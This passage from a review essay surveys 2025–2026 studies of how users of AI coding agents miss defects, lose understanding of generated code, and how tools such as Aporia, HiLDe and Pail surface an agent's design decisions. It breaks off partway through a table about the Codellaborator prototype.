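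Other experiments found less benefit from experience. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, knowledge of Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 15 professional engineers who completed security tasks with AI assistants. Some had learned to program before AI tools were common, some had adopted them mid-career and some had always used them. An engineer's group did not reliably predict how secure their work was. These results don't necessarily conflict, since years in the profession and skill in a language are different things. Skill may also help more when people can devise and run their own tests, as they could in the gym study.

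Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra five minutes went to repairing the defect and testing again after finding it, so the difference doesn't by itself show that agents should slow their users down. The averages for individual tasks don't suggest a simple effect of time either, since the billing task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time.

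Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect (62%) than on tasks where they didn't (43%). They may have been reading or thinking, but a keyboard log can't confirm this. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished the defects people fixed from those they missed, so there is little evidence here that a product could use these signals to detect inattention.

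In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built attention checks into a code completion tool used by students. Students with longer dwell times did better on the checks, and those who frequently accepted suggestions with the Tab key did worse. Careful students may both take longer and do better on the checks, so this doesn't show that a forced delay would help careless ones.

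### Complex code and AI labels

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to the code. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, how complex the code was and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect.

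That result is surprising given what reviewers report. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human ones. Both findings could be right, because the survey measured what people reported, while the experiment measured single decisions about small revisions. A reviewer may ask for more tests on an AI's pull request and still overlook the same wrong line.

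In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) showed 32 practitioners human-written code, with parts of it labelled as AI-generated. Each part carried the label for some participants and not for others. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when it was more complex. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length as on unlabelled code, which the researchers took to mean that they read it no more closely. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether participants found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped people catch mistakes.

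Labelling code as AI-written may still help in some settings. In a 2024 laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, 28 students repaired AI-written code. Knowing where the code came from changed how they inspected it and improved some measures of their performance. But the students' task was to find and fix faults, whereas a reviewer deciding whether to accept a change may hope to find none. On present evidence, an agent would probably help reviewers more by splitting a complicated change into simpler ones than by only labelling its code as AI-written.

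### Confidence without detection

People who miss a mistake usually still feel confident. In the gym study, participants rated their confidence in 43 of the solutions that still contained a silent defect, and 34 of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Seeing their first-round results did not make their ratings noticeably more accurate in the second round. The programmers who judged assertions for Kaufman and colleagues rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether their judgements were right or wrong.

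Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. Sixteen participants in the gym study fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost a point higher, out of five, on the task where they succeeded. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checking across tasks, because a participant who always gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than one who gave low ones. Asking users "are you sure?" before a merge would therefore provide little information. Asking whether they had checked this change as carefully as usual might provide more.

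Research on misplaced confidence in AI-assisted code predates coding agents. In the best-known early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals security-related programming tasks. Some had an assistant based on Codex, an OpenAI code-writing model that predates the agent of the same name. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

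Other experiments with AI assistants had more mixed results. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reviews two of them. In one, with 58 students, those who had Codex introduced at most 10% more critical security bugs than those without it. In the other, with 25 participants, GitHub's Copilot made code more secure on the more complex problem and had no significant effect on the simpler one.

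Mousavi and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 44 professional Java developers. The two tasks were to set up an encrypted connection to a server and to let a program read a count of unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. Each developer did one task with Copilot and the other without it. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the Gmail program working, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But nobody in either condition wrote fully secure code, although they all knew the researchers would assess security.

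Few developers realised that their solution was insecure. They acknowledged it in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and in 3 of 44 with it. The difference is in the same direction as Perry and colleagues' result, but it was not statistically significant. Most developers failed to recognise the problem even when they had written the code themselves, so AI can't be the only cause of the overconfidence. Whatever the cause, an agent's user who feels sure of the code has no reason to ask for another check.

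Asking Copilot to improve code security can fix some flaws, but only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with it. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the saved chats and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected insecure or unspecified encryption versions in 13 of 14 cases and added a missing check of the server's name in 42% of cases. For the Gmail program, though, it did not mention three missing protections, including one that stops an attacker from using an intercepted authorization code.

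## Experiments on what users understand when an agent writes the code

Most participants in the gym study checked the agent's code, but many did not think of the test that would have exposed the defect. Someone who knows how a program works is more likely to think of such a test. Programmers used to gain much of that knowledge by writing the program themselves, so researchers have begun to test what they know about a program when an AI writes it.

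Some of these studies test whether people know what their program contains, what each part is for and what would happen if they changed it. Others test whether people have learned a skill they could use elsewhere, such as working with a new library. A few measure ownership, the feeling that a program is one's own. The shop owner could know exactly how the password reset behaves without being able to write one, and could feel that the site is theirs without that knowledge or skill.

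### A web game, with and without an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build the same small web game, a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column. The students had 50 minutes and three starter files, for the page's structure (HTML), appearance (CSS) and game logic (JavaScript).

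Half the students used Aider, an open-source coding agent that edited their files. It showed each edit as a diff, which the students could accept or reject, and the interface added a summary of up to two sentences. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of a few lines, so these students had to write the game themselves or adapt the snippets. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers did not tell the students that they would later be asked about the code.

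The agent users finished sooner, and their games met more of the requirements. Then everyone answered 12 questions about their own program without being able to look at it, apart from short extracts in the questions. Another model, GPT-5.2, fitted the questions to each student's code. One question, for example, displayed the function that draws the board and asked what it was for. Another asked what would happen if the label that the JavaScript uses to find the status message changed in the HTML. (The message would stop updating.)

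| Question type | Agent users | Chatbot users | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the names that appear in your code | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Pick your own code from two equivalent versions | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Say what a piece of your code is for | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Say what would happen if the code changed | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and researchers usually call 0.8 or more large.

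When asked to pick their own code from two versions, the agent users did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. This may not matter much for oversight, because both versions did the same thing. It is more worrying that they were wrong over a third of the time about what a piece of their program was for.

Agent users and chatbot users did equally well at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not its code. The scores don't fit the first explanation well, because chatbot users found these questions the hardest of the four types.

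The agent users also had more code to remember. Their JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot users, and agent users with shorter files tended to score higher, so length could explain part of the gap. The researchers checked whether unfinished games had led to easier questions, and the gap remained after they adjusted for how much of each game worked.

This happened even though the agent users had a diff of every edit and a summary of every run. Some said they could see the website working in the preview and felt no need to review the changes. One rarely reviewed anything, even though they believed this would be "detrimental in the long run". The experiment did not compare different displays, so a better summary than the two-sentence one might have helped. But it shows that users can have an exact record of the changes in front of them and still learn little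 from it.

### Accepting edits without looking

Agent users could accept edits file by file, accept them all with one click, or override them. If they sent another prompt instead, the interface accepted the pending edits automatically. Students who did this averaged 62% on the comprehension questions, while those who accepted edits file by file averaged 78%.

Only six students accepted edits automatically and seven reviewed them file by file, and some students used several methods. The file-by-file reviewers had scored higher on a web programming quiz before the task (71% against 60%). The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for quiz scores, but understanding the code could still have led students to review it, because a student who follows the code has more reason to open a diff. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the chatbot users' average.

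Knowledge of web programming predicted comprehension in both groups. It predicted the quality of the finished game only among chatbot users, because nearly everyone who used an agent made a good one. A manager or teacher therefore can't tell from a working program how well the person who delivered it understands its code.

### Extending the game without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, color the symbols and build a reset button. They could all use only the snippet chatbot, so those who had used the agent now had to work on the code themselves.

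The two groups did about equally well. After adjustment for prior knowledge, agent users scored an estimated 4 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so the true difference could be sizeable in either direction.

Balepur and colleagues attribute the near tie to two effects that cancel out. In their statistical model, agent users gained about 18 points from starting with a better game and lost about 20 from understanding it less well. This split is less certain than the overall comparison because the researchers could randomly assign the tools but not comprehension. Students who understood their code may have differed in other ways that helped them extend it.

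Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested comprehension by having people look for faults. The 35 students, academic staff and professional developers each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat assistant, not an agent. The experimenter then planted faults in both. On average, participants found 11% more of the faults in the code they had written by hand, and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

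Some experiments find no loss of understanding. Oertel and colleagues cite a 21-person experiment that found no major differences in comprehension between people with and without AI. In a 15-person experiment, GitHub Copilot helped people finish tasks in an existing program but did not improve their understanding of it. Experiments this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

### Learning a new library

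*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied the knowledge programmers need to write their next program, which can outlast their memory of the current one's details. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant running GPT-4o. The assistant could see their code and write complete solutions, but the programmers had to put the code into the file themselves, so it was not a coding agent either.

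Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Anthropic, which supported the research, says participants knew that a quiz would follow. It reports that those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and those who hadn't scored 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect was fairly large (d = 0.74). The assistant saved about two minutes on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

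The gap was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without the assistant had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with it. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without it learned how Trio works by fixing these errors themselves. If so, an agent that fixes its own mistakes before the user sees them gives the user less practice at debugging.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how participants used the assistant. Four participants had it write all the code, and they finished fastest but averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions about it, and they averaged 86%. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaging 65%. Participants who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

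These groups are small, and participants chose their own way of working. In the web game experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on comprehension, about the same as those who copied the requirements into the prompt. Asking for an explanation may help only when the person has a particular question in mind.

Shen and Tamkin did not test an agent, but they expect agents to reduce learning even more than chat assistants do, because agents need less participation. InfoQ (2026) quotes the blogger Tom Smykowski, who argued that the experiment is about learning things that are new to you, not about how AI affects programmers in general. This is a fair limit on the result, since a developer who already knows Trio would have had less to learn, and the shop owner may never have wanted to learn it. The lost learning matters more for a junior developer who will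 later have to review an agent's use of Trio.

### More finished work, less sense of what happened

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared a coding agent with GitHub Copilot, the kind of tool many developers were already using. The 20 participants were students who used Copilot regularly and had never used a coding agent. Each spent 40 minutes with Copilot, which offered code completion and chat, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7. The tasks were harder than the web game and included fixing bugs in established scientific software and adding features to a plotting library.

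Participants solved 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. When they succeeded, they spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 with Copilot. Including the agent's working time, the total with the agent was about 28 minutes, so users saved effort but did not finish sooner.

The researchers surveyed participants about their understanding but did not test it. 55% of participants said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though the overall preference for Copilot on this question fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Some messages to the agent suggest why some participants found its output harder to understand. One participant asked whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and another had not expected it to create ten files of more than 1,000 lines each.

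*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared two modes of Copilot: Ask, which answers questions, and Agent, which does more of the work. In the experiment, 24 developers used one or the other for tasks in an unfamiliar program. Agent mode cut the average time by 61.7% and the reported workload by 57.4%, but the code was not significantly more correct. Developers also moved from active collaboration to passive supervision, a role Bainbridge thought people performed badly. The experiment did not measure what the developers understood.

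### Feeling that the program is yours

*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) surveyed 33 students who had built applications in pairs with current agents, mostly Claude Code and Codex. The students credited themselves with about half of the ideas but only a fifth of the code. Most said they could not explain the code to a colleague or change it without the agent.

Students' sense of ownership did not depend on how much of the work the agent had done, according to the project records, but it was stronger among those who said they had read more of the generated code. Reading may create a sense of ownership, or students who care about a project may read more of its code. The assignment discouraged reading, since it asked each pair for at least 100,000 lines in a week. Most pairs fell far short, but the median project still had about 11,000 lines.

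To keep students in charge, the course expected them to write a specification, a description of what each part of the code should do, before the agent wrote it. But agents committed 69% of the specifications, sometimes after a prompt of only a few words. A student could therefore feel ownership of an idea but have little agency, because the agent had decided most of the details.

The studies differ in both the tool and the outcome:

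| Study | Tool | Was it a coding agent? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | Aider or a snippet chatbot | Aider only | Tested knowledge of one's own program |
| Oertel and colleagues | Chat assistant or none | No | Faults found in one's own code |
| Shen and Tamkin | Chat assistant or none | No | Tested skill with a new library |
| Chen and colleagues | OpenHands or Copilot completion and chat | OpenHands only | Self-reported understanding of the output |
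| Appelt and Glauben | Copilot Agent or Copilot Ask | Copilot Agent only | Speed, workload and behavior |
| Pinto and colleagues | Claude Code, Codex and others | Yes | Ownership and self-reported knowledge |

### How much a user needs to understand

Users may not need to understand the code. Programmers already depend on libraries they have never read. If an agent can explain, repair and extend a program as well as write it, it may not matter if users lose the skill of understanding every line. One student in the web game experiment asked what the point of learning was "when the AI can build it out for you".

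The experiments give this view some support. Agent users predicted the effects of changes as well as chatbot users did. They also extended their games about as well, even after the researchers took the agent away, and outside a laboratory users would normally still have the agent. The agents in the controlled experiments ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and a newer agent can probably maintain more of the code it writes.

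Some users would have no program at all if they had to understand its code. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do, and 36.9% described work that had previously been beyond their reach. Requiring people to deliver only code they could have written would rule out much of that work, as well as the shop owner's password reset.

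This is a good argument against having to know every line, but a weaker one against having to know about decisions. An agent needs only seconds to change how long a reset link lasts, but the owner has to know to ask. An agent that works on the shop's code a year later may find the 24-hour limit and assume that the owner wanted it.

The comparison with libraries is also imperfect because thousands of people may use a popular library, and some will find and report its faults, while perhaps no one but the owner and the agent will ever look at the shop's reset code. Choudhuri argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so people have to supply the remaining judgment.

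A more reasonable standard is that users should know what the program does in the cases they care about, and which choices in it could have been made differently. The shop owner could meet it without reading any JavaScript. Professional developers may need to know more. Balepur and colleagues point out that developers sometimes have to explain their program to others or work without AI, for example during an outage or on confidential code.

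None of these experiments tested that standard directly. In the web game study, one student's agent added board styling that the task did not call for, but the questions covered names, code and functions, not whether students knew about such additions. A study of Aporia, a prototype tool, comes closer because it compares what users believe about their program with what the code does.

The controlled experiments show that people can finish a program with an AI and know less about it, or about the library it uses, within the hour. They can't show whether this causes trouble later, because no participant had to maintain a program. Most participants were students or junior programmers, and the programs were mostly small. The loss may also look less serious in a small game than it would be in a larger program, because a player can see nearly everything the game does, while a preview of a payment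 system won't show how it handles a refund that arrives twice.

To test the argument properly, researchers could have two groups maintain similar programs with a current agent for several months. Only one group would first study how its program works and which choices the agent had made. The researchers would then change the requirements and plant faults that the agent tends to miss. If both groups kept their programs working equally well and were equally happy with how the programs behaved, users of such programs could safely leave understanding them to the agent.

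## Tests of tools that bring an agent's design decisions to the user

Many coding agents write a plan before they edit anything, but a user can read the whole plan without realising that the agent has settled something they care about. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example. Nikos, a developer, is writing software to manage conference paper submissions, and he asks an agent to control who can see what on each paper's page. The agent returns a long plan in prose and pseudocode, and states in one sentence of it that authors will not see their reviewers' names.

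That sentence makes the conference single-blind. Nikos would have preferred double-blind review, in which reviewers don't see the authors' names either. The plan accurately states the rule the agent will follow but doesn't mention the alternative, so nothing prompts Nikos to think of it. The plan is also long and sensible, so the easiest thing to do is approve it.

In the talk *co-active ai-assisted programming*, Polikarpova (2026), one of Aporia's designers, gives a similar example with Claude Code. The user asks it to move a data pipeline from local files to BigQuery, Google's cloud database, and answers its plan with "Looks legit, go for it!" The finished code combines two tables without first limiting the search to the relevant parts of each, which is expensive. Either this wasn't in the plan or the user didn't recognise it as a choice.

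Chat has the same problem. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Jun and colleagues (2025) had five students build small interactive programs with ChatGPT and Claude over six weeks. The chatbots' descriptions of their code often left out critical decisions, and usually put the ones they included in paragraphs that the students almost never read closely. The students' own decisions also scrolled out of view as the chat grew, and the models became less likely to follow them. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes a similar fault in a prototype assistant, which made design suggestions early in a chat but did not keep them visible later.

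### How Aporia works

Aporia, a prototype VS Code extension, replaces the plan with a list of separate decisions. After the user types a goal, an agent reads the project and writes yes/no questions about it, such as "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" Clicking on a question shows reasons for answering yes or no and links to the relevant code. The user can answer, comment on or dismiss the question. In the example, this question reminds the user, Nikos, that he also wants to hide authors from reviewers, so he answers yes and adds that in a comment.

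Each answer goes into the Decision Bank, a list that stays visible beside the code. The user can change or withdraw any decision and can add decisions that the agent didn't ask about. For every decision, Aporia writes tests that check whether the program follows it. When the user clicks "Implement plan", the agent changes the code and runs these tests. The user can then use the Decision Bank as a checklist while trying out the program.

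For the shop's password reset, Aporia might ask whether a link should stop working after one use. If the owner said yes, Aporia would write a test of that behavior, which could expose the defect that the existing tests missed.

The designers changed Aporia after pilot sessions in which users had trouble keeping up. Too many questions at once overwhelmed people and too few left them idle, so Aporia reveals five at a time. The designers replaced written answers with yes/no answers and an optional comment, which they found took less effort. They added the code links because users wanted to think about each question in relation to their own program. Full tests were too much to read, so the editor collapses them and shows a one-line summary of the input and expected output. Users also struggled to match questions to the resulting decisions and tests, so the designers gave all three the same wording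 and order.

These lessons come from informal pilots, and nobody compared five questions with three or ten. A yes/no question such as "Should links last 24 hours?" also has the drawback of inviting the shop owner to agree.

### What Aporia's users knew about their programs

Fourteen programmers tested Aporia: six professional engineers, six graduate students and two undergraduates. All of them used coding agents at least a few times a week. Each did one 25-minute task with Aporia and one with Claude Code, which wrote plans and only occasionally asked questions. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers varied the order of the tools and tasks. One task was Nikos's access control, and the other was to give administrators a filtered, ranked list of possible reviewers for a paper.

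After each task, the participants described the rules their program now followed, without access to the code or the running program. The researchers divided each description into single policies. For access control, they filled in one grid from the description and another from the code, then compared the two. Each grid covered four kinds of user (administrators, authors, reviewers and everyone else) and five kinds of information, such as the PDF and the reviewers' names. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the PDF, so that cell was a mismatch. Another participant's program ranked reviewers alphabetically, but the description didn't mention ranking, so the researchers counted that policy as "not described".

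| Result | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Policies described per participant | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Described policies that conflicted with the code | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Policies in the code that the participant did not describe | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The difference in conflicts was statistically significant. Participants held an average of a little over one false belief each with Claude Code, and about one for every two people with Aporia. Kasibatla and colleagues also estimate that mismatches were 79% less likely with Aporia after adjusting for task and order, although the averages in the table differ by only about 61%. Their model seems to treat every policy as a separate observation, but one misunderstanding can produce several mismatches in the same person's grid, so the estimate is probably less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

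Aporia may have reduced mismatches because its questions taught users what their program did, or because its tests made the agent follow users' decisions more faithfully. In the PDF example, the participant may have had a clear intention that the code failed to carry out. Only the first effect would be evidence that the questions kept users informed.

The last row of the table is closest to the problem of implicit decisions, because it counts behavior that was in the program but missing from the user's description. Aporia's users left out fewer policies, but the difference could be due to chance. Users may also have known about some of the policies they left out and thought them too minor to mention.

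Aporia's users made about three times as many decisions as Claude Code's users. The researchers counted each answered question or added decision in Aporia, and split messages to Claude Code into decisions of a similar size, a step they acknowledge was partly subjective. The count also includes careless answers, and one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Still, nine of the 14 participants said that Aporia had raised considerations they hadn't thought of, and one of them estimated that without it they would have missed at least five of their decisions.

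The extra decisions did not significantly increase reported workload. On a five-point scale, average mental demand was 2.50 with Aporia and 2.43 with Claude Code, and effort was slightly lower with Aporia. With 14 people, the study could easily have missed a small increase. It also can't show how long someone would spend on the questions if they could stop whenever they liked.

### Where Aporia fell short

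Participants rated the usefulness of the Decision Bank 4.4 out of 5, the questions 4.1, and the test suites 3.3. Eleven said they did not always engage with the tests from either tool, and one found Aporia's tests too long to verify. Several read the names of the test groups to decide what to try in the running program, a use the designers hadn't expected. A short heading that names a behavior to check may therefore be more useful to users than the test code beneath it.

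Four participants found some questions irrelevant, and one of them called some "too detailed" and others "too obvious". Another participant added a decision to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded an author, although the system held no data about mentoring or funding. Some participants didn't know when they had made enough decisions to start. Three had trouble changing direction partway through a task, because Aporia gathers decisions before it writes any code and has no open-ended chat. Many said they would choose Aporia for critical work or when they were unsure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent for small edits.

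The survey after each task may itself have helped participants check their work. Seven participants began to doubt their work with Claude Code while describing its rules. One remembered that papers pass through many statuses and concluded, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." The researchers did not see this with Aporia, perhaps because its users had already considered more cases. An agent with no Decision Bank could similarly ask users to state the main rules they expect before it shows its own list.

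### Marking choices inside the code

*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) is a code completion tool, not a coding agent, and the choices it brings to the user are much smaller. A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from several candidates. Most tools discard the other candidates. HiLDe highlights the points where a different token would significantly change the program, and the user can open a list of alternatives with short explanations. If the user picks one, the model rewrites the code from that point on.

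The model's own uncertainty was a poor guide to what to highlight. A model may be uncertain about a variable's name, which hardly matters, but confident about a popular function that is unsafe. In pilots, too much highlighting also overwhelmed users. The designers therefore had a second model rate how much each alternative would matter, and adjusted the tool until it marked only a handful of points. Likewise, a coding agent that reported only the choices it was unsure about might never mention a 24-hour link, because 24 hours is a common value.

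Eighteen programmers, 16 of them students, did two short tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary completion tool that used the same model and offered up to five complete alternatives. Their code averaged 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary tool, a reduction of 31%. In a task that involved storing passwords, every solution written with the ordinary tool used an insecure method, because the tool suggested only one, weak way of scrambling them. HiLDe listed stronger ones. Participants made 71% of their deliberate security repairs with HiLDe.

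They spent an average of 76 seconds on each suggestion before accepting it, compared with 36. Whole tasks took about two minutes longer, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Reported workload was similar, but three participants found the highlights and alternatives overwhelming at times. Choosing an alternative could also undo earlier choices further down, and some participants didn't bother to make them again.

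The experiment suited HiLDe, because the researchers picked tasks in which the model was likely to write vulnerable code and had adjusted the tool's instructions slightly towards security. Even so, in a task about restricting access to a folder, HiLDe users often chose an alternative that closed one way out of the folder, but none closed a second way, through links to files elsewhere. The only person to close both used the ordinary tool and looked up the documentation. A list of alternatives helps when it includes the right one, but it may also lead people to stop looking for others.

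### Information overload in Pail

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built a tool called Pail after their work with the five students. A panel beside the code and chat has four lists: design questions, requirements the user has confirmed, implicit decisions found in the code, and terms that the user and the model should both understand. Items come with a reason and two or three alternatives, and a "Try" button makes the change immediately. For example, if Pail has built a word game with drag-and-drop controls, the panel lists those controls as an implicit decision and offers tapping instead.

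Eleven people used Pail to make small games, simulations and interactive features. Ten found the panel useful, and all 11 came across at least one alternative they hadn't considered that influenced their design. This evidence is weaker than that from the studies of Aporia and HiLDe, because the study didn't compare Pail with another tool and the researchers encouraged people to use Pail's features. No participant singled out the list of implicit decisions for praise, although several got ideas from it or from the list of terms.

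Nearly all participants complained of too much information. They could read the panel comfortably when they paused, but each click on "Try" changed the code, the chat and the lists at once. One participant described reacting with "Ah! What part of this is important?" Once people lost track of the code, catching up took so much effort that they often put it off until something broke.

Participants also made little use of the written reasons, because they found it easier to try an alternative than to judge an argument for it. That makes sense for a game, where the result appears on the screen. Access rules are harder to try out because the user has to log in as several different people, and some of Aporia's users did rely on its reasons and code links when they were unsure.

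Few of Pail's users returned to larger questions, such as whether the program suited its audience, while they were making rapid small changes. They usually reconsidered their approach only when it had failed. Aporia avoids some of the overload by having one list instead of four, but its questions come before this rapid work begins. Neither study shows how to get users to reconsider a decision during that work.

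### When agents should ask

These tools depend on an agent asking good questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agents received an incomplete request. Before they started coding, they could ask as many questions as they liked of a simulated client, an AI model that knew the full requirements. A task counted as successful only if the finished software passed every test.

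The researchers tried four arrangements with two of the models:

| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request and the supplied files | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions asked before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Answers to questions asked at any time while coding | 26% | 13% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking before coding made a very large difference, which is a reason to be wary of settings that discourage clarifying questions, such as Claude Code's auto mode. But some of the gain probably came from asking about routine details. The tests could run only if the software accepted the right inputs and produced output in the right form, and agents often had to ask what those were.

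Agents also stopped asking too soon. Across nine models, excluding unusually short and long conversations, the clients had fully stated only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when the agents ended the conversation. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks. Its users would have been in a similar position to the people in Aporia who didn't know when they had made enough decisions, except that the agent decided when to stop.

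Surprisingly, agents did worse when they could also ask during the work. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused new answers with assumptions they had already built into the code. The agents may also have put off questions because they could ask later. The comparison covers only two models, neither among the strongest, so better agents might handle late answers well.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at set points in the work instead of letting them choose when to ask. In one set of tasks, which involved using various software tools, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded in at least one of three attempts 40% of the time. This rate rose to 78% when agents learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only to 44% when they learned it halfway through. Supplying missing information about which data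 to use helped less at the start, but the benefit declined more gradually with delay.

The paper's code-repair results are more encouraging about late questions. When the missing information was a rule or limit, the success rate was 56% without it, 81% if it arrived a tenth of the way through, and 68% if nine-tenths of the way through. This contradicts the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint does worse than none. There were only 18 code-repair tasks, so the percentages are rough. But the pattern is plausible, because an agent can often add a limit to finished code, whereas a wrong goal may mean starting again.

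By default, the models that Gulati and colleagues tested asked questions at poor times. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and the first question came about halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked any. Newer models may behave differently.

### Questions that users can answer

Asking fewer questions can work as well as asking more. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from bug reports, which reduced an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then trained a small model to ask about details that were likely to matter and that the person reporting the bug was likely to know. The agent fixed as many bugs with this model's help as with GPT-5's, although the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per report and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

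Questions about things the user could observe were easier to answer than questions about the program's internal state. So an agent could reasonably ask the shop owner whether customers often share a mailbox, but not how the login module stores its sessions. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer, which is only a rough guide to what a real person would know.

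In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), human annotators remove or obscure three to five critical pieces of information in each task. An agent can recover a piece only by asking a question that directly targets it, so a vague question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" would recover nothing. According to Gulati and colleagues, the benchmark penalises agents for asking too much as well as for failing to ask.

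In the three experiments described above, a program acted as the user and supplied the missing information. Simulated users don't get tired, step away or click "yes" without reading, so these experiments show how information helps an agent but reveal little about how many questions a person will answer carefully. The studies of Aporia and Pail provide more evidence about users' attention, but they had only 25 participants in total.

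### Asking first or reporting later

The choices most worth asking about early are those that much of the later work depends on and those that are hard to reverse. For the password reset, the agent might ask whether customers should get a link by email or a code by text message, because it would have to rebuild most of the feature if it guessed wrong. How long the link stays valid is easy to change until the feature goes live, so under the interruption rule a line in the closing report could be better than a question, provided the owner reads the report.

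The interruption rule leaves out a disadvantage of reporting later, which is that people who have seen one solution find it harder to think of others, as the students who worked with ChatGPT and Claude found. The owner may read "links last 24 hours" and accept it, just as Nikos accepted single-blind review. It would help if the agent named the alternative and said what it would change: "Links last 24 hours. One hour would be safer if someone else can read the customer's email, but some customers would have to request a second link."

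An agent can't ask about everything in advance, because some decisions emerge only during implementation. Suppose that while writing the reset code, the agent finds that some pairs of customers share an email address. It must then decide whether a link should reset one account or both. The owner probably didn't know about the shared addresses, and the agent couldn't have asked about them before looking at the data.

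Such cases would fit well in a list like Aporia's Decision Bank. The agent could make the choice provisionally and add it to the owner's decisions, marked as its own. The owner could then read the list during a natural pause, as Pail's users did without trouble. None of these studies tested that arrangement, and it would still depend on the agent recognising that it had made a choice. Having the agent write the feature several times and comparing the versions would reveal some of the choices it had overlooked, but not one it made the same way every time, such as a 24-hour limit. To reveal that kind of choice, the agent could list other plausible values, much as HiLDe shows the candidates its model did not choose, and a second model could judge which of them would matter to the owner.

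## Tests of tools that show users what the agent changed

A list of an agent's decisions helps only if users see it when they have time to think about it. *Assistance or Disruption?* presents Codellaborator, a prototype assistant built to find out which moments are good for showing users information, and whether watching the assistant work helps them.

### Timing and presence

Codellaborator ran on GPT-4 and shared a code editor with the user. Six events could lead it to act without a prompt:

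| Event | Why it might be a good moment |
|---|---|
| The user does nothing for 30 seconds | They may be stuck |
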